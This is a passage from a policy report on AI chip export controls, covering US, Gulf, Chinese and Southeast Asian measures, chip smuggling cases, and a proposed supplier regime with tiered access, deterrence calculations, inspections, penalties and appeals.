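| China | Nearly all sales barred | Licence needed, including for large-scale use of chips abroad |

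Of these countries, India has gained the most from the change. Malaysia and Singapore lost a fixed allowance, although the new rule does not cap how much the bureau may approve. The November rule also removed the control on model weights that the diffusion rule had introduced.

### The Gulf agreements

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia negotiated their own terms. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced a planned five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would operate much of it. Reuters reported a preliminary plan for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42.

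In return, the Emirates promised to bring their national security rules closer to the American ones and to guard against diversion. They also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. The financing condition has no counterpart in the older regimes, and few countries could afford it.

Approvals came more slowly than the announcements suggested. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. G42's limit was about a third of the yearly amount reported for it. The department said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but did not detail them.

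Microsoft provided better evidence of delivery than an authorisation, which does not show that any chips arrived. It said the same month that it already had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the Emirates under earlier licences. But Microsoft, an American company, controlled those chips.

### The American AI Exports Program and Pax Silica

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies put together a package of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and the government helps them sell it abroad with diplomacy and finance. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes a new office that is to be the main gateway for these exports. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

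The Chinese news site 新浪网's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had selected the programme's first 33 packages by mid-November, and that companies could apply for support with specific export opportunities from 30 November. Selection does not guarantee help, because a federal notice makes any assistance conditional, as EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen* (2026) reports. A foreign government can therefore choose among the packages but is unlikely to have received one yet.

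*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the programme should serve American foreign policy instead of approving deals that companies would have made anyway. Developing countries make a similar complaint about health aid under the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme adds little if a rich buyer could have bought the chips without it. It would matter more to a country whose universities and hospitals could not afford compute at the market price.

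Pax Silica is the closest thing to a club of AI suppliers. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to make supply chains for chips, minerals and energy more secure, and Singapore was among the first to sign its declaration. By June 2026 the group had 24 member countries, according to The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation*. Members promise to protect sensitive technology and cooperate on investment, but they have not agreed on a common control list or on when to refuse a sale.

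Members can expect investment and easier trade. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that the State Department began a programme in August 2026 to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies. The United States and nine partners, including India, have since also signed the San Francisco Declaration. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and notes that their financing and oversight are uncertain.

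The Panama project is the closest of these plans to traditional export control assistance. If the money arrives, Panama, a transshipment country, would receive nearly as much as the latest total EXBS could commit worldwide.

### China's offer

China attaches fewer stated conditions to its help. In UN debates about AI, "capacity-building" usually means help developing and using the technology, which is closer to capability transfer than to customs training. More than 140 states co-sponsored a resolution on the subject that China proposed in the General Assembly, which adopted it without a vote in July 2024. In an action plan published two months later, China promised ten training courses and seminars by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries.

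In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The proposal appeals to governments that resent the supplier regimes because it presents AI as something to share and includes developing countries in the discussion. But membership would not give these governments compute, and ten courses cannot train many people from more than a hundred countries.

Open-weight models are a more substantial benefit. Companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish the weights of their models. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and are some months behind the strongest closed American ones. A university in the port state can download one, adapt it to a local language and keep it on its own computers. The university doesn't need a licence or a diplomatic agreement to do this, but it does need chips, and the best ones are American.

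China may make its newer technology harder to obtain. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not using models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

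The controls are not yet final. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. The university in the port state could keep a model it had already downloaded. It would be less certain of getting the next version, since officials could still delay or refuse a release under simplified licensing.

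### United Nations plans

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both include developing countries but do not supply equipment. Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI skills, data and affordable compute, with a target of up to $3 billion.

The fund would depend on voluntary contributions, as the IAEA's technical cooperation does. Even at its full size, it would be small compared with private investment. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia alone attracted 123.5 billion ringgit, about $30 billion, for data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. UN money would most help countries that such investors ignore.

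### How chips reach China through third countries

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Grunewald and Fist had to rely largely on press reports and sellers' claims, so the median is better evidence that the problem was large than of its exact size.

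Prosecutions account for far fewer chips. In November 2025 American prosecutors charged four people in Florida with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, including 400 A100s that had already arrived. In December they announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. That would be about 5,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each.

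Singapore has prosecuted on different grounds. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud, alleging that they lied to suppliers about who would use servers worth about $390 million. The servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. Singapore can bring a fraud charge without enforcing American export law.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, helped make remote access a central issue in the dispute. American officials had been investigating whether the company helped Chinese customers obtain restricted Nvidia chips. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its trade blacklist, citing a risk of diversion. Blacklisting does not require a conviction, and Singapore is still investigating whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law.

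The United States complicated its own request for help in December 2025, when President Trump said it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China (BNN Bloomberg, *How Nvidia's Jensen Huang got entangled*, 2026). Malaysian officials may reasonably wonder why their country should spend money stopping H200s from reaching China when the United States is willing to sell them there. The United States answers that licensing lets it choose the buyers and hold back better chips.

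### What changed in Malaysia and Singapore

In July 2025, Malaysia began to require a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of advanced American AI chips, using the Strategic Trade Act it had passed after the Khan affair. Ten days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the United States was drafting chip restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand. The timing suggests that this threat prompted the rule. Earlier EU assistance may have made a quick response easier, but it does not explain why the government acted that month.

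In October 2026 Malaysian customs seized AI chips worth 49.5 million ringgit (about $12 million) while pursuing a suspected smuggling ring at the country's main airport, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). That is about 400 chips at the same assumed price. The seizure does not show how many chips got through.

After the November rule, Malaysia told the operators of its 117 approved data centre projects not to host or do business with the blacklisted companies. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for a list of the companies that import Nvidia's chips. He told parliament that Malaysia could hardly enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips" (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). More customs courses would not solve this problem,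 because sellers and American officials hold much of the missing information.

Singapore has the same difficulty. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government had asked the United States for information about Megaspeed and that "not all of it was forthcoming" (Wong Pei Ting, 2026, *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). He said Singapore does not enforce American export controls but does not want companies to use Singapore to get round them. The two governments are working on a way to share information so that the United States can enforce the controls itself.

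This arrangement lets Singapore help without accepting that American rules bind it. Its success will depend on what the United States shares and what Singapore lets American investigators check.

Fear of losing access appears to have influenced Malaysia and Singapore more than training did. Malaysia's data centres need American chips, and Singapore's trade depends on its reputation. The prospect of gaining access had a clearer effect in the Emirates, where a company could see what it would receive for a specific change. G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies and began removing Chinese equipment before Microsoft agreed in April 2024 to invest $1.5 billion in it.

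Malaysia and Singapore got less for cooperating. Malaysia had its permit rule and Singapore had joined Pax Silica, yet both were on the November list of countries that need licences. American officials could argue that the earlier measures were inadequate, since a permit rule for moving chips doesn't cover renting them out. But a government deciding whether to adopt similar controls will notice that neither country got an exemption.

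### What recipient states want and fear

Malaysia wants to keep American investment without turning away Chinese companies. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept an American condition, still under negotiation, that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States. Companies from China or elsewhere could still invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes Anwar as saying "we have no other choice" if the country wants to advance its electronics industry.

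The Malaysian government is worried about jobs as well as chips. On 6 December The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reported that Anwar had told two ministers to meet chipmakers because the restrictions could affect tens of thousands of Malaysian workers. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported that bankers had halted about half of the financing deals for planned data centres before the rule came out. Some of those projects depend on Chinese demand, so a licence to import American chips would not be enough to save them.

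Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, wants "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng 2026, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*). The November rule gives American companies something like this by letting them bring chips into Singapore without a licence, but a Singaporean bank or university needs one, however well it guards its chips. If a country's own institutions have to wait for licences while foreign companies do not, the country may host a lot of compute but control little of it.

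In the Philippines, the doubts concern what the country would give up. In April 2026, the United States announced plans for a 1,619-hectare site there under Pax Silica. The Philippine Daily Inquirer's editorial *Pax Silica* (2026) called for a transparent review because the announcement gave so few details. By September, indigenous communities and activists had formed a network to oppose the project, according to Rodriguez's *Indigenous communities, advocates launch network opposing Pax Silica* (2026). A government may welcome a technology agreement that burdens people who had no part in negotiating it.

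*The US-China AI chip war*, an opinion article in Eco-Business, describes two dilemmas for Southeast Asia: whether to align with American or Chinese technology, and how to prevent the illegal diversion of chips. The two are connected because a government may lose Chinese business if it helps with American enforcement, or American chips if it refuses.

Buying from both sides would reduce dependence on either, but it has become risky. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's advanced AI chips could break American export rules. A week later, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 of those chips, and her office withdrew the statement the next day. Chinese open-weight models are easier to combine with American hardware, since a data centre can replace a model within days. Replacing chips would take years and a great deal of money, so the chip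 supplier has far more power to change terms later.

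## How an AI supplier regime could combine controls with access

Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf states each bargain with Washington separately, and none of them can know in advance what it would get for adopting another control. An AI supplier regime could instead publish standing terms under which any state that guarded the technology would receive a stated amount of it. No group of governments has tried this, but researchers have proposed versions of it since 2023.

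### Published proposals

Several early proposals were for treaties. Trager and colleagues (2023) wanted an international organisation to certify which states meet AI safety standards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) explains that certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. If the large suppliers joined, other countries would have a commercial reason to join too.

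The promised benefits are often vague. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would commit governments only to "collaborate in good-faith" on ways to distribute the benefits of safe AI. The port state from the earlier example could not plan a budget around that commitment. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) considers a "Frontier AI Collaborative" to spread access, but questions whether it would help poor communities more than other development projects would.

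*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) comes closest to describing a supplier regime. O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits, and use export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting those two commitments. Most states willing to accept all three parts could join. O'Keefe thinks the regime could start much like COCOM, the Cold War export control body, and wants recipient states to help design the benefits from the beginning.

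*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose participants would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that complied with an international agency's safeguards. A state that lost access could regain it by complying again. Belfield points out that few suppliers would have to agree, because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. By comparison, each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

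*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also proposes conditional access. It cites Klein and Patrick (2024), who examined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model for AI, and Robinson (2025), who wants the United States and China to set up an international AI agency by 2028.

Some proposals would also restrict the suppliers themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to limit the scale of AI training, track chips and preserve access to existing applications. Non-member states would have less reason to complain about double standards, but the two rivals would first have to accept limits on themselves.

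Recent proposals from American think tanks would require less of suppliers. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) proposes that democracies speed up approval of each other's data centres, do joint safety research and agree on how to report AI incidents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) proposes directing American export support to treaty allies and important "swing states" in the Global South. Both proposals are partly meant to keep other countries from depending on China. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) observes that rivalry with China already influences how AI's benefits spread.

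### Who could join, and on what conditions

O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join. A regime that wants to reduce diversion has good reason to admit non-democracies too, because smugglers choose ports and data centres regardless of whether the country is a democracy. Suppliers could still refuse technology to a government likely to use it for repression, but they should publish that condition with the others.

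Suppliers would lose useful partners if they demanded exclusivity. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter warning that countries could not combine Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group, with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is unclear whether the department sent the letter. Kazakhstan had joined both Pax Silica and China's rival AI organisation. A state that trades with both sides is a likely route for diverted chips, so its cooperation would be useful to suppliers.

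The abandoned American diffusion rule mixed the two kinds of condition. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that companies seeking a larger allowance would have had to meet the security standards and cut their supply-chain ties with China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping country tiers, treating partners such as India and Poland better, and using chips as leverage in deals with swing states. Individual deals can suit a country's circumstances, but they favour governments with money or influence. A regime could publish minimum terms for everyone and negotiate only what goes beyond them.

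The conditions could increase with the value and risk of what a state receives:

- **Basic access.** A state names a contact official and accepts rules on misuse. Its universities, clinics and ministries get training, help with safety testing and cheap use of models on the suppliers' servers.
- **Large-scale remote compute.** The state also adopts the regime's control list, requires licences to re-export AI chips, and obliges its cloud companies to identify large customers.
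- **A large data centre.** The state also keeps a register of chips, admits inspectors and protects model weights against theft.

The port state could start with the first level while still drafting a re-export law. It would benefit early, unlike adherents to the older regimes, who receive little beyond information.

Belfield would go further and require every country that imports the best chips to regulate the most advanced AI models. Such a law would have nothing to regulate in a country where nobody trains these models. The port state could instead promise to pass the law before any company there began a very large training run.

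Partners would also need a chance to comment on the rules. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) treats a voice in governance as a benefit in itself. It cites a UN report that found 118 countries were party to none of the major non-UN AI governance agreements it sampled. The regime could send partners each draft change to the control list and publish its answers to their comments. Members would keep the final decision, as under similar proposals for the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

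### What suppliers could offer

The main forms of access differ in how useful they are, how easily suppliers can take them back, and what can go wrong.

| Form of access | Value to the recipient | Can suppliers withdraw it? | Main risks of diversion or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote compute | High for universities and companies with trained engineers, and needs no new building | Yes, almost at once | A customer rents it on to a banned developer or trains a dangerous model |
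| Data centre in the partner state | High if local users get a share: investment, skilled jobs, more control over data | Partly, by withholding repairs, software and new chips | The operator smuggles chips out or rents them to banned customers |
| Use of models on suppliers' servers | High for ministries, clinics and small firms, and needs little expertise | Yes, almost at once | Users plan cyberattacks, resell accounts or train a rival model on the answers |
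| Open weights | Considerable for users with their own chips, who can adapt the model and keep data private | No | Anyone can remove the safeguards |
| Training of engineers | Modest at first, but lasting | Only future courses | Engineers emigrate or join a banned developer |
| Help with safety testing | Lets a government judge the models it buys, with little direct income | Only future help | Testers leak ways round a model's safeguards |

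Model access would reach the most people soonest, if they could afford it. Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month at early 2025 prices, which was 9 per cent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Prices have been falling, but a discount would not help the roughly one-third of the world's people who lack reliable internet access.

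A data centre takes much longer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. The port state might therefore follow the rules for two years or more before it received any chips. Suppliers could provide remote compute in the meantime. The port state could attract investors with quick permits, because each year of delay costs an American data centre of 100 megawatts about $550 million over its life.

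A government that hosts a data centre may not control it. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* finds that the Gulf projects vary significantly in how much control American operators and the host governments have. A government that wants compute for its own hospitals and universities should write their share into the contract.

The value of training depends on what graduates can do afterwards. The Atlantic Council reports that the American AI exports programme includes a "tech corps" within the Peace Corps to help partners use AI in public services. But Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022. Engineers are more likely to stay if they have access to compute, so suppliers would do better to offer training and compute together.

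Open weights are valuable, but suppliers cannot use them to reward good controls, because a state that tolerates smuggling can download the same file as a state that prevents it. Leicht adds in *Import Imperatives* that developers may stop publishing open models.

The most serious objection to wider access is that it would spread dangerous capabilities. Dennis and colleagues warn that nobody can revoke some forms of access once they are widespread. They also worry that having more developers at the frontier would increase the pressure to skip safety tests. These risks are a good reason to begin with access to models on suppliers' servers, where the developer can keep safeguards in place and close accounts.

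If Anyone Builds It's *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a draft treaty article with commentary, would presume approval for chip sales between parties but not for sales of chip-making equipment. A reason to withhold the equipment is that a country with its own factories could leave the agreement and keep producing chips, whereas chips it had bought would be useful for only a few years.

Refusing access also has risks. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023) reviewed controls during and after the Cold War and found that denial slowed determined states but rarely stopped them, and encouraged them to develop the technology themselves. It also found that cooperative arrangements were weaker but more durable. This supports offering access to states that mainly want civilian uses, but it does little to justify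 sending thousands of chips to a government that will not let anyone check how it uses them.

### Quick withdrawal and dependence

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. It restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

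A hospital relying on Fable 5 in the port state would have lost access to it for nearly three weeks, although nobody there had broken a rule. Anthropic's other models kept working, so the hospital could have switched to one of them if its software allowed.

Being able to cut off access this quickly helps against diversion. A cloud company that finds a banned customer can close the account the same evening, whereas smuggled chips usually can't be recovered. But it also gives suppliers power over the partner in disputes unrelated to diversion. Dennis and colleagues describe how a country might come to rely on foreign models for public services and then face a threat to revoke them unless it changed some other policy. The threat works better the more a partner depends on the access, so a careful government has reason to avoid depending on it.

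Leicht distinguishes three dangers for importers: higher prices, reduced supply when the exporter wants the compute for itself, and a complete cut-off. Being able to change providers deals with higher prices, and contracts with several providers in different countries help with reduced supply. For a complete cut-off, Leicht suggests secure local data centres for the most sensitive work and a weaker model from a close ally as a fallback.

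Richer countries might try to avoid the problem by building their own models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a joint project, with the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Leicht thinks countries other than the United States and China cannot keep up with the spending frontier models require. The port state could not afford to lead such a project in any case.

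A regime could ease the tension between controls and access by dividing access into two parts. Suppliers would promise never to withdraw the first part as a penalty. It might include a modest local data centre running open models for hospitals and schools, and several months' notice before any change to other public services. The second part would consist of new chips, large amounts of remote compute and the newest models, and suppliers could suspend it after a breach. A suspension would then fall mainly on the data centre industry, which has the most opportunity to divert chips, and less on patients.

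Suppliers would keep considerable influence under this arrangement. Belfield notes that new chips soon make older ones uncompetitive, so a company that cannot buy the next generation falls behind even if its old machines still run. But this penalty takes effect slowly and may not deter an operator who wants to sell the chips and disappear.

### When the threat of losing access works

Suppose a partner gains G by allowing diversion. Suppliers detect the diversion with probability p, and the partner then loses access worth L. The threat of losing access deters the partner only if the expected loss, p × L, is greater than G. If G is $30 million and L is $200 million, p must exceed 30 ÷ 200, or 15 per cent. These numbers, like those in the table, are invented.

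Suppliers may detect a breach and still not carry out their threat. If q is the probability that they do carry it out, the condition becomes p × q × L > G. A rival supplier reduces L by replacing some of what the recipient would lose.

| Situation | Expected loss once caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers always act, and no rival steps in | $200 million | More than 15% |
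| Suppliers act half the time | $100 million | More than 30% |
| Suppliers always act, but a rival replaces half the access | $100 million | More than 30% |
| Suppliers act half the time, and a rival replaces half the access | $50 million | More than 60% |
| Suppliers act a quarter of the time, and a rival replaces half the access | $25 million | No chance of detection is high enough |

In the last case, even certain detection would not deter the partner, because it expects to lose less than it gains.

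Suppliers may be reluctant to penalize a partner that breaks the rules, because their companies would lose sales and the partner may be an ally or host a military base. A smaller penalty that suppliers always impose may therefore work as well as a full cut-off that they might not impose. If a full cut-off would cost the partner $200 million but the partner expects it only one time in four, the expected cost is $50 million, the same as losing a quarter of its access every time. The smaller penalty is also easier to reverse after a mistake.

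The calculation treats the partner as one decision-maker, which is rarely accurate. A data centre company might collect the $30 million while universities and other firms lose access. That company has no reason to stop unless its own government punishes it or suppliers cut it off directly. The government may care about L, but that helps only if it knows about the diversion and can act on it.

Critics of such a bargain expect rivals to offer better terms. China's World AI Cooperation Organization started in July 2026 with 29 founding members, according to Brookings, and Chinese open-weight models cost very little to obtain. O'Keefe warned in 2024 that a programme with conditions would have to compete with Chinese help that carried fewer conditions.

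Suppliers probably cannot win that competition on price. But a rival reduces L only to the extent that its product can replace the suppliers' product, and substitutes are easier to find for models than for chips. Suppliers can also make their offer more valuable by keeping its terms stable, which costs less than matching every discount. If Chinese chips caught up, the suppliers' advantage in chips would shrink, and the regime would need China's cooperation or a much higher chance of detection.

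Falling costs could also weaken the bargain. Dennis and colleagues note that cheaper models may spread AI's benefits without a special programme. If cheaper models reduced L from $200 million to $120 million, the necessary chance of detection would rise from 15 to 25 per cent. Leicht replies that companies and governments compete with others that have the best AI, so a cheap older model may not be enough. This argument is more convincing for a bank or an army than for a clinic whose needs are met by an older model.

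G may also fall, since smugglers earn less from an outdated chip. The regime should therefore remove old chips from its control list promptly. Otherwise, the port state would spend money guarding goods that suppliers no longer had much reason to protect.

### Who pays

Grants alone would not give the port state enough to lose. If suppliers gave it continuous remote use of 500 advanced chips, at an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour, the grant would cost about $11 million a year, or $33 million over three years. If this was all the port state could lose, suppliers would have to detect more than 91 per cent of diversion for the expected loss to outweigh a gain of $30 million. Most of the $200 million in the earlier example would therefore have to come from the right to buy chips and services commercially.

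Dennis and colleagues reasonably warn that suppliers could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then present permission to buy it as a benefit. Keeping the control list short would limit this problem. Belfield and co-authors estimated that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips, so most trade could continue without conditions.

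Commercial customers can pay for commercial data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, and they advise governments not to spend scarce public money on such a profitable industry. Public money would do more good if spent on universities, hospitals and the port state's inspectors.

Loans could help buyers that are creditworthy but short of cash. According to the Atlantic Council, the American exports programme includes new financing through the World Bank, the US Export-Import Bank and the American development finance agency. The new financing would be a large change if it materialises. Dennis and colleagues report that the Export-Import Bank authorised only about $8 million for purchases of American AI technology between January 2020 and September 2023.

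A levy would fund grants more dependably than yearly donations. Belfield mentions a French commission's proposal for a "1% AI" mechanism to fund computing infrastructure in developing countries. A regime could charge half a per cent on licensed chip exports. If those exports were worth $10 billion a year, the levy would raise $50 million, close to the latest EXBS total. Chip companies would probably pass some of the cost on to buyers, including those the programme was meant to help.

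### Checking compliance

Belfield suggests giving each advanced chip a unique identity, recording every change of owner in a register, and auditing a random sample. The sample doesn't have to be large. Suppose the operator of a data centre in the port state has smuggled out 1,000 of its 25,000 chips, or 4 per cent. An inspector who looks for four randomly chosen chips has about a 15 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, and looking for 60 raises the chance to about 91 per cent. The inspector would have to choose the serial numbers on the day, so that the operator could not borrow chips to fill the gaps.

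Suppliers would also need records of large customers and how much compute each one used, because counting chips would not catch an operator who rents them to a banned developer. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify customers' workloads to check that nobody is training a high-risk model, which need not involve reading the customers' data.

For partners that want privacy, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends "confidential computing", which hides a government's data even from the cloud company that processes it. At least two American companies offered it in countries including Brazil, India and South Africa by April 2026, though some buyers cannot afford the extra cost. Confidential computing would also make it harder for the regime to see what a customer was training, so it might have to judge protected workloads by the customer's identity and the amount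 of compute used.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that participants confirm the compute used in training, the type and size of each model, its safety tests and any limits on its use. Those details matter for a company that trains frontier models, but a port state that only hosts chips could report much less.

Suppliers would also have a duty to share information. Malaysia and Singapore have both asked the United States for information they needed to investigate chip sales. Under a regime, exporters could enter each delivery in the register before it left, and the port state's customs service could compare the entry with what arrived.

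O'Keefe would combine inspections by international experts with peer reviews, in which member states assess each other. Partners would accept a mixed team from supplier and partner states more easily than an American one. Governments could also ask the mixed team to inspect data centres in supplier states. Companies would worry about trade secrets, so inspectors should see serial numbers and usage totals but not customers' data or model weights.

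### After a breach

O'Keefe would expel states that break the rules and cut them off from frontier hardware and software. *The Open-Weight Paradox* would refer serious or repeated violations to a multilateral body, with export controls and loss of shared compute as possible results. Both are severe penalties for a government whose customs service missed one shipment. A regime would need smaller steps before them:

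1. Suppliers send the port state their evidence and give it 30 days to investigate. They can stop deliveries to the suspected company at once.
2. If the company cheated and the government acts against it, the penalty stays with the company.
3. If the government does nothing, suppliers suspend new chips and large-scale remote compute for the whole country.
4. If officials took part in the diversion, suppliers can also end existing contracts, apart from the protected services for hospitals and schools.

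Each suspension should state what the partner must do to end it, and should lapse after six months unless a majority of members vote to renew it. If renewal required consensus, one government friendly to the partner could end the suspension early by blocking renewal. Members would still control their own licences, so a member that wanted the suspension to continue could keep refusing sales after it lapsed.

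### How a partner could appeal

A partner could take its case to a panel of three people, one chosen by the partner, one by the suppliers and the third by those two members. In an emergency, suppliers could suspend access before a hearing, but they would have to give reasons within three days and attend a hearing within 30. Some of the evidence would come from intelligence agencies. Panel members with security clearance could examine it and give the partner a summary, though the partner might not trust a case based on evidence it could not see in full.

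Anthropic asked for something similar after the June order. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company had an interest in getting its product back on sale. A hospital that lost access to the same model would have had as much reason to ask for an explanation, but it would have had nowhere to complain.

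Appeals would help suppliers as well as partners, because the threat of losing access deters less if partners could lose it even when they obey the rules. If the partner in the earlier example, with $200 million at stake, sees a 25 per cent chance of losing access for reasons unrelated to its conduct, good behaviour protects an expected value of only $150 million. The chance of detection needed to deter diversion then rises from 15 to 20 per cent. A fair hearing that prevented arbitrary cut-offs would bring it back down.

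Partners would still doubt that suppliers would obey a panel. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 wealthy countries met the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023. Nuclear suppliers also tightened their rules after making an exception for India. A contract with a cloud company would not protect partners enough, because the company must obey its own government's export orders, as Anthropic did.

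Suppliers could instead deposit money with an institution such as the World Bank before the programme began. If the panel found a suspension unjustified, the partner would receive compensation from the deposit. A $20 million deposit would not replace $200 million worth of access, and a supplier government that believed its security was at risk might accept the loss. But it would have to pay for breaking its promise, and the port state's hospitals would have some money for another provider while access was down.
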